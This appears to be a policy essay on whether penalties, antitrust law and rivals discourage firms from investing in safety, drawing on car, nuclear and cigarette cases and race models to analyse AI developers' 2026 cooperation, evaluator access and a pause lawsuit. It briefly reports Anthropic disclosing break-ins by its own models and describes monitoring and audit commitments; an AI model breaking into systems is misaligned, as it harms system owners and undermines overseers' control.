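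Democrats had suggested that the inquiry was retaliation meant to deter other carmakers from joining the deal. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) denied this in a letter to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse. It pointed out that the published terms had one signature block for all four companies and contained the words "we all agree". An agreement among competitors can be illegal even if a state takes part and the aim is popular. The department said it dropped the matter after confirming that each company had made a separate agreement with California.

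The legal question was real, but the letter is a defence by an interested party. Whitehouse had demanded an explanation and was holding up an antitrust bill that the department wanted. In the letter, the department said it first looked at the deal in early August 2019 because of press reports. John Elias, a career official in the antitrust division, gave Congress a different account in June 2020, a few days after the department sent the letter. He testified that the division's political appointees ordered staff to open an investigation the day after President Trump attacked the carmakers on Twitter. Both accounts could be true if officials had been reading about the deal for a fortnight before anyone told them to investigate.

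Retaliation is therefore plausible but unproven. The companies paid lawyers and spent about six months under suspicion, but they kept their deal. If the department had asked them, it could probably have learned sooner whether they had signed an agreement with each other or only with California.

The inquiry and the European case show that antitrust law depends little on whether an agreement makes anyone safer. The Commission fined carmakers for agreeing not to make their cars cleaner, while the Justice Department investigated others over a possible agreement to reduce emissions. AI developers that coordinate on safety also risk being investigated.

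### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

Car executives long said that safety doesn't sell, and the usual proof was Ford's experience in 1956. The Henry Ford, the museum that holds the advertisement, repeats a mild version of the story in *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. It says that promoting safety did not sell more cars, and that many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

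All of Ford's 1956 models had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to give way slowly in a crash, and buyers could add seat belts and padding. Ford set aside a third of its advertising budget, about $7 million, to promote these features. Chevrolet, its main rival at General Motors (GM), advertised power and new styling, and took the lead in sales. In late January 1956 Ford's management ordered its publicists to play down safety, and new advertisements that didn't mention it appeared in March. The sales figures come mostly from *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation.

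It was a bad year for every carmaker. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5%, but the industry's fell by 26.6%. Had Ford's sales fallen at the industry's rate, it would have sold about 25,000 fewer cars than it did. Shares of new registrations hardly moved:

| | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 50.7% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Ford | 30.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Chrysler | 12.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

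The optional safety features sold well. Ford said that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, compared with 4% who had chosen power steering in its first year. Ronan also gives another figure of 11% for belts. Ford had to ask suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month for 1,000 a day. These comparisons somewhat overstate buyers' interest in safety, because the padding cost only $16 and Ford supplied both features at cost.

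Ronan concludes that safety sells, but some of his figures point the other way. Ford's share was around 27% early in 1956, while the safety advertisements were running, and about 28.5% by the end of the model year, after they had stopped. The campaign's admirers would predict the opposite, though the difference is small and could have other causes. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, finds that Ford neither gained nor lost ground to Chevrolet, which seems about right. The campaign is weak evidence either way on whether safety sells.

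Whether anyone acted against Ford is less certain. The campaigner Ralph Nader, whom Ronan follows here, wrote that a GM executive called Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object, and that others lobbied Ford managers who had once worked for GM. Nader was a fierce critic of GM, and Ronan offers little independent support for the story. GM's general hostility is better established. It refused to join Ford and Chrysler in funding Cornell University's research on crash injuries, and critics said it believed any talk of accidents took the fun out of driving and hurt sales.

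GM certainly followed Ford. It had said it would not offer seat belts, but by late autumn 1955, after Ford had started advertising them, it was offering them as an option. This is a fairly good example of the race to the top that Amodei hopes for, though the race was short.

Ronan also estimates that the ten-year delay in adopting belts led to 200,000 deaths. This estimate uses Ford's figure of 20,000 lives saved a year if belts were in general use. Ford's withdrawal alone can hardly have prevented general use. Nash, a smaller carmaker, fitted belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found only 1,000 in use a year later.

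### Nuclear operators that pressed the laggards

The American nuclear industry shows the opposite pattern. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged the reputation of every company that ran a reactor. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all their plants.

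INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes staff on loan from other utilities, watches the operators at work and compares the plant with best practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shares the rating with the industry's chief executives, but does not publish it. In his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes annual meetings at which the executives saw how their plants compared, so a utility with a bad rating had to face the people whose business it was putting at risk.

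A bad INPO rating also costs a utility money, because its insurer considers the rating when setting premiums. The utilities jointly own this insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. Careful utilities therefore help pay for a careless one's accident and have good reason to charge it more.

A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, covers harm outside the plant. If the damage exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor at recent rates. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

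Peer pressure could reach a company's top executives. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that had criticised the plant for years, told the directors of its owner, Philadelphia Electric, that management's plans for reform were inadequate. The chairman and the president left soon afterwards. Peer pressure was not the only influence, because the regulator had already closed the plant, and INPO would probably have had much less influence without a regulator behind it.

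### What separates the cases

The saw and cigarette cases differ from nuclear power mainly in how one firm's behaviour affected its competitors. A safer saw or cigarette threatened to make every competitor look negligent, whereas a nuclear plant threatened its competitors only if it was careless.

| Case | What others stood to lose | Evidence that they acted |
|---|---|---|
| Smog controls | The cost of matching a cleaner car | Allegations, settled without trial |
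| German diesel cars | The same, and perhaps tighter limits | The companies' own acknowledgement |
| Liggett's cigarette | Lawsuits from smokers | Findings proposed by one side |
| SawStop's brake | Lawsuits from injured users | Testimony, but no trial of the claim |
| California emissions deal | The administration's planned rollback | The inquiry is certain, its motive disputed |
| Ford's campaign | Sales, if talk of crashes scared buyers | Mostly one critic's account |
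| Nuclear operators | Money and public trust after another's accident | Ratings, premiums and pressure on managers |

Rivals also need some way to put pressure on the safer firm. Liggett depended on its competitors for a joint legal defence, and SawStop at first needed its competitors to buy licences. Ford needed nothing from GM, which is accused of no more than phone calls and lobbying. A safer firm that can sell directly to the public, as SawStop eventually did, is much harder for rivals to stop.

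When the utilities founded INPO, most of them had a local monopoly, so a company that lent its engineers to a struggling plant was not helping a rival take its customers. Saw makers and carmakers had to compete for customers. Peer pressure on laggards may therefore be hard to copy in a market where they compete with the leaders.

AI developers have a motive to belittle a rival's safeguards and also a motive to press careless rivals to improve. If one company shows that a safeguard works and costs little, as Anthropic claims for its newer classifiers, a competitor without it will find it harder to tell a court or a regulator that such protection is impractical. But a serious accident at one developer could bring stricter rules for all of them. The second motive is weaker than it was for the utilities, because AI developers have no jointly owned insurer and no law that makes them share the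 cost of an accident.

These cases are weaker evidence than they might seem that people punish those who contribute more. Brown & Williamson's alleged threat comes closest, because it was a response to Liggett's safety work. But Brown & Williamson was protecting itself from lawsuits, and a threat that works costs almost nothing, whereas players in the experiments had to spend their own money to punish others.

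### How common such cases are

Seven cases are very weak evidence of how often rivals or officials act against careful firms, because disputes are more likely to be recorded than safety measures that meet no opposition. Suppose 1,000 companies each take an expensive safety measure, and rivals or officials act against 20 of them. If half of those disputes reach court or the newspapers, the public hears of ten. If a historian or journalist writes about one in every hundred of the other 980 companies, the public hears of about ten of those too. About half of the known cases would then involve an attack, although only 2% of the companies were attacked.

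The known cases also undercount the problem, because the most effective way to stop a safer product is to keep anyone outside the industry from learning that it was possible. The Commission's German case rested on a confession by a cartel member, which stood to gain €727 million by making it. SawStop says it first learned in 2010 of the vote at the Power Tool Institute, when a former Ryobi engineer testified about it in someone else's lawsuit.

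## Whether penalties stop developers cooperating on safety

If Alder loses customers or falls out with the government because it held back a model for a month of testing, it will probably test less next time. Other developers, including its rival Birch, may decide against such tests after seeing what happened to Alder, even though nobody has penalised them. If Alder was penalised for publishing its test results, companies will publish less, and outsiders will find it harder to tell which of them are careful. Punishing careless developers also becomes less effective, because a developer has little reason to become careful if it may be punished anyway. Herrmann et al. found a similar effect in cities where players punished contributors as well as free-riders.

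### How large a sanction has to be

In the short race that Han and colleagues modelled, a developer with a careful rival earns 51 per round by being careful and 61 by skimping on safety. A sanction of about 10 on careless developers would remove that advantage. If careful developers lose *k* because of their safety work, they earn 51 − *k*, and the sanction must be at least 10 + *k*. With *k* = 20, the required sanction rises from 10 to 30.

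A developer with a careless rival needs a larger sanction to make it careful. It earns about 1 by being careful and 31 by skimping as well, so the sanction must exceed 30 + *k*. The damage from a penalty on careful developers can therefore continue after the penalty is removed. Suppose both developers are careful and the sanction for carelessness is 25. If someone then imposes a penalty of 20 on careful developers, both start to skimp, because even with a careful rival the sanction would now have to be 30. Removing the penalty doesn't make them careful again, because each now has a careless rival and would need a sanction of over 30.

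Real sanctions also miss some careless developers and hit some careful ones. If a sanction of size *F* hits a careless developer with probability *q* and a careful one with probability *r*, it keeps both developers careful when (*q* − *r*) × *F* is at least 10. If it hits careless developers half the time, the required size is:

| Chance of hitting a careful developer | Sanction needed |
|---|---|
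| 0% | 20 |
| 10% | 25 |
| 25% | 40 |
| 40% | 100 |
| 50% | No sanction is large enough |

Secrecy increases the sanction needed to deter carelessness. If careless developers stop reporting incidents, so that their chance of being sanctioned is only 30%, and careful ones still face a 10% chance, the sanction has to double from 25 to 50.

### Punishing, rewarding and pledging

Han and colleagues also let developers enforce safety themselves. In one version, a careful developer can punish a rival that skimped on safety in the previous round by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but this slows the careful developer too. In most experiments on cooperation, punishment works only if it harms the punisher much less than the target. In the race it can work even when both lose the same amount of speed, because if the careless developer is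 brought to a halt, neither finishes and the careless one never collects the prize. Punishment this strong favours careful developers throughout the dilemma zone, the range of disaster probabilities in which everyone would be better off careful but hardly anyone is. Punishment that only slows the careless developer can still favour careful ones in part of that zone.

In another version, careful developers speed each other up by sharing knowledge or staff. A developer that accepts help and gives none does better than one that gives it, so helpers stay rare. Helpers can still displace careless developers and make room for other careful ones, if the help speeds up the receiver more than it slows the giver. In one example, skimping on safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and help slows the giver by 1.5 units of speed and speeds up the receiver by 3. The disaster probability above which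 helpers tend to beat careless developers then falls from 0.78 to 0.44. It stays at 0.78 if the help speeds up the receiver only as much as it slows the giver. Punishment did at least as well as reward in most of the dilemma zone.

Punishment does harm when the risk is low. When the probability of disaster is below 0.33, developers earn most if they all take the risk, but punishment that sets the punisher back a little and its target a lot stops them from doing so. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They recommend rewards, which don't cause it, when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

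That advice is based only on the developers' own losses. Two careful developers earn 51 each and two careless ones earn 77 each if no disaster happens, so the developers do better by being careless as long as the probability of disaster is below about 0.34. If a disaster also does outsiders ten times as much harm as the 77 that the developer loses, carelessness benefits society only when that probability is below about 0.03. Over-regulation is therefore a serious worry for a product that can only ruin its maker, but much less of one for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

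*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) looks for a way to encourage safety when the risk is unknown. Before the race, each developer may pledge to be careful, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. If one developer then breaks the pledge, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that never pledged may take risks without punishment, but it can't exploit a pledger, because pledgers also skimp on safety when their rival refuses to pledge. In the simulations, developers that honestly refused to pledge did best when the risk was low. Those that pledged and punished breaches did best in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and nearly all developers were careful when the risk was high. When punishment was inefficient, some developers pledged and cheated.

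Developers could keep such pledges even if they were punished somewhat for doing so. In the example, two developers that keep their pledges earn 51 each and two that race earn 31, so a penalty for pledging could reduce each developer's payoff by up to 20 before both would rather race. The penalty for breaking a pledge must still be about 10 larger than the penalty for keeping it. Neither paper tests the effect of attacks on careful developers. Han and colleagues mention that a company might slow a rival for bad reasons, for example with a cyber-attack, but they modelled only careful developers acting against careless ones.

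### Cooperation while Anthropic was under sanction

Developers cooperated more on safety after the government turned on Anthropic in February 2026, which suggests that penalties do not quickly destroy cooperation. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps, starting with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access (Holland & Knight, *AI Pacing Agreements*). He also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise on evaluators.

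On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to hire an outside auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A committee of each company's board is to review compliance. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, so it was cooperating on safety with a government that was still penalising it.

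This is good evidence that sanctioning one leading developer doesn't prevent all cooperation, but poor evidence that it has no effect. The companies might have agreed on more without the sanction. Amodei cited July's break-in at Hugging Face as a reason to act, and alarm about it may have outweighed any fear of the government.

The companies also cooperated on testing and audits, which the government had never punished. They showed less solidarity over Anthropic's military limits. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract within hours, although that was too soon for it to have learned much from Anthropic's punishment. A penalty may discourage other developers from copying the measure that provoked it but barely affect their other safety work.

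Anthropic also kept disclosing its problems. In July, five months after the ban, it reported break-ins by its own models. But by then a court had suspended most of the government's measures, and a company without that protection might have kept quiet.

### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic put its promise on evaluators into practice first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was starting to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge a redaction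 in public.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is less independent because Anthropic will pay for its evaluations and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate.

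OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (*Don't Worry About the Vase*, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. One of the four, Apollo Research, had argued in September that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The point is sound, although Apollo has an interest in making it because it wants to do more of this work.

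Both companies had earlier tried to get significant control over what reviewers could publish, saying they were worried about trade secrets. That reason is plausible, so not every restriction on disclosure comes from fear of punishment.

The White House and the six signatories set the first deadlines for the accord on 3 December (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*):

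| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance |

The scheme of Han, Lenaerts and colleagues depends on a penalty for breaking a pledge, which the accord lacks because it is voluntary. A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and perhaps tougher regulation. If it falsely claimed to have been audited, the FTC might also be able to act, since US law bans deceptive business practices.

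So far the developers have mostly agreed on measures that put them at little disadvantage in a race. Six evaluators with office passes hardly slow a company of more than 5,000 people, and none of the controls in the accord limits how fast a company may build its next model. A developer that took a long pause alone would face a much larger penalty, and cooperation on such a pause has produced endorsements and a lawsuit.

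### Antitrust law as a penalty on cooperation

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they normally condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether it had a good purpose. A joint pause in AI development could count as one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four versions of a coordinated pause that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed:

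| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when a model fails a danger test | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each developer agrees with the same auditor to pause when anyone's model fails | Uncertain, but lower if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective |
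| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Pausing alone carries the least legal risk of any option apart from a law, but it also does the least to solve the problem in the race models, because the developer can't be sure that anyone else will pause.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not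 wait for one.

The claim looks weak on the public evidence so far. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and several chief executives praising the same essay does not obviously amount to one. Anthropic also released a new Opus model ten days after the essay, which suggests it had not agreed to slow down. Altman's remark helps the plaintiffs most, but it could equally mean that OpenAI would act alone.

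Even a weak case costs money to defend against, and companies may respond to this one by discussing safety less openly. Amodei publicly asked for permission before coordinating on pace, and the plaintiffs are now using his request as evidence against his company. The suit penalises proposing cooperation, though the plaintiffs may sincerely believe that a slowdown would cheat subscribers.

Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption but friendlier to narrower safety work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice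 Department's antitrust division, invited leading developers to discuss any concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine cooperation on safety is already legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements and adds that the Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance.

Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. This argument is persuasive for information about attacks and faults, since, according to Mondaq, the agencies explained in 2014 why sharing cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law if properly designed. It is less persuasive for a long pause, because although each company is free to pause alone, in the race models it then bears the whole disadvantage.

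Companies have had little official guidance on where the line runs. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for views on new ones in February 2026, but had issued none by July (*The “Safety” Cartel*). Felstead makes four proposals in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026):

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, and Felstead would admit those that demonstrably reduce a risk, if they are temporary, transparent and open to review.
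- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
- The agencies could issue new guidelines with explicit safe zones for safety research.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

If ten million subscribers each lost $5 because of an unlawful pause, the companies would owe $150 million in damages under the ordinary rule and $50 million under the act.

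Only the first proposal directly addresses a joint pause. Companies would learn from guidelines and reviews what the agencies intend to do, and courts might find them persuasive, but private plaintiffs like those in California could still sue. Miller thinks developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about testing and incident reports, which make up most of developers' joint work so far.

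### Which penalties the protections remove

| Protection | Penalty it reduces | Penalty it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Common safety rules | Competitive disadvantage, and antitrust risk for whatever the law requires | Retaliation against limits stricter than the rules |
| Antitrust guidance | Fear of the federal agencies | Private lawsuits |
| Narrower procurement powers | Designations and bans used as punishment | Loss of the contract itself |
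| Liability for harm | Part of a careless rival's advantage | Lawsuits that use a careful developer's own disclosures |

Common rules do the most to protect developers that invest in safety, because they penalise carelessness by every developer at once. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety protocols, which lets customers and recruits compare them but doesn't help a company that falls weeks behind because it paused and its rivals didn't. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the dangers they find. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 add to the pressure for a single American standard, though a national law would not reach a foreign developer that doesn't sell in the country.

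Congress could prevent another dispute like Anthropic's by limiting supply-chain designations to hidden sabotage, which is how Judge Henderson read the existing law. It could also require a hearing before a designation takes effect. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, but it might have to accept a restricted model inside systems that other contractors build for it. Congress could address this by giving the Pentagon a narrower power to exclude a model from a particular weapon system if the model would refuse a lawful task, without calling its maker a security threat.

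Because liability depends on harm, it is less likely than an official's decision to penalise a careful company by mistake. But injured people could use a developer's own incident reports against it in court, which would discourage openness. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving credit for prompt disclosure. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance emphasising monitoring and independent testing for prosecutors who assess companies' controls on AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). If prosecutors treat companies with good controls more leniently, those companies will get some return on their safety spending.

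### Small firms and cartels

All of these protections could help the largest developers at the expense of everyone else. The usual worry is the fixed cost of compliance, which a revenue threshold largely addresses. SB 53, for example, places extra duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If one of those duties were a $2 million test, it would cost any covered company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue.

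A threshold doesn't help if the leading companies write the tests. *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company helping to set a safety standard also influences whether and when a competitor can release a model. Its main example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected partners exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model so that they can find security flaws in important systems. Anthropic has a good reason to restrict access to a powerful hacking tool, but doing so also gives the partners a tool their competitors can't buy. This danger would be smaller if a body that the developers don't control chose the partners and wrote the tests.

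The objection to joint limits on pace is stronger. If companies all slow down, they can spend less and face less pressure to cut prices, while customers wait longer for better models. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The terms of an agreement are easier for outsiders to judge than the motive, because a slowdown would equally suit a developer worried about safety and one seeking higher profits. A pause that begins when a model fails a published test and ends when the fault is fixed is hard to use as a cartel, especially if the agreement doesn't cover prices. An open-ended promise to slow down would be much easier to abuse.

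An exemption could even make AI less safe. The German carmakers used their talks about cleaner exhausts to avoid competing to cut emissions further than the law required. AI developers allowed to discuss safety could similarly agree on a modest level of testing that no one would exceed. Congress could guard against this by protecting only agreements that set a minimum and leave every company free to do more.
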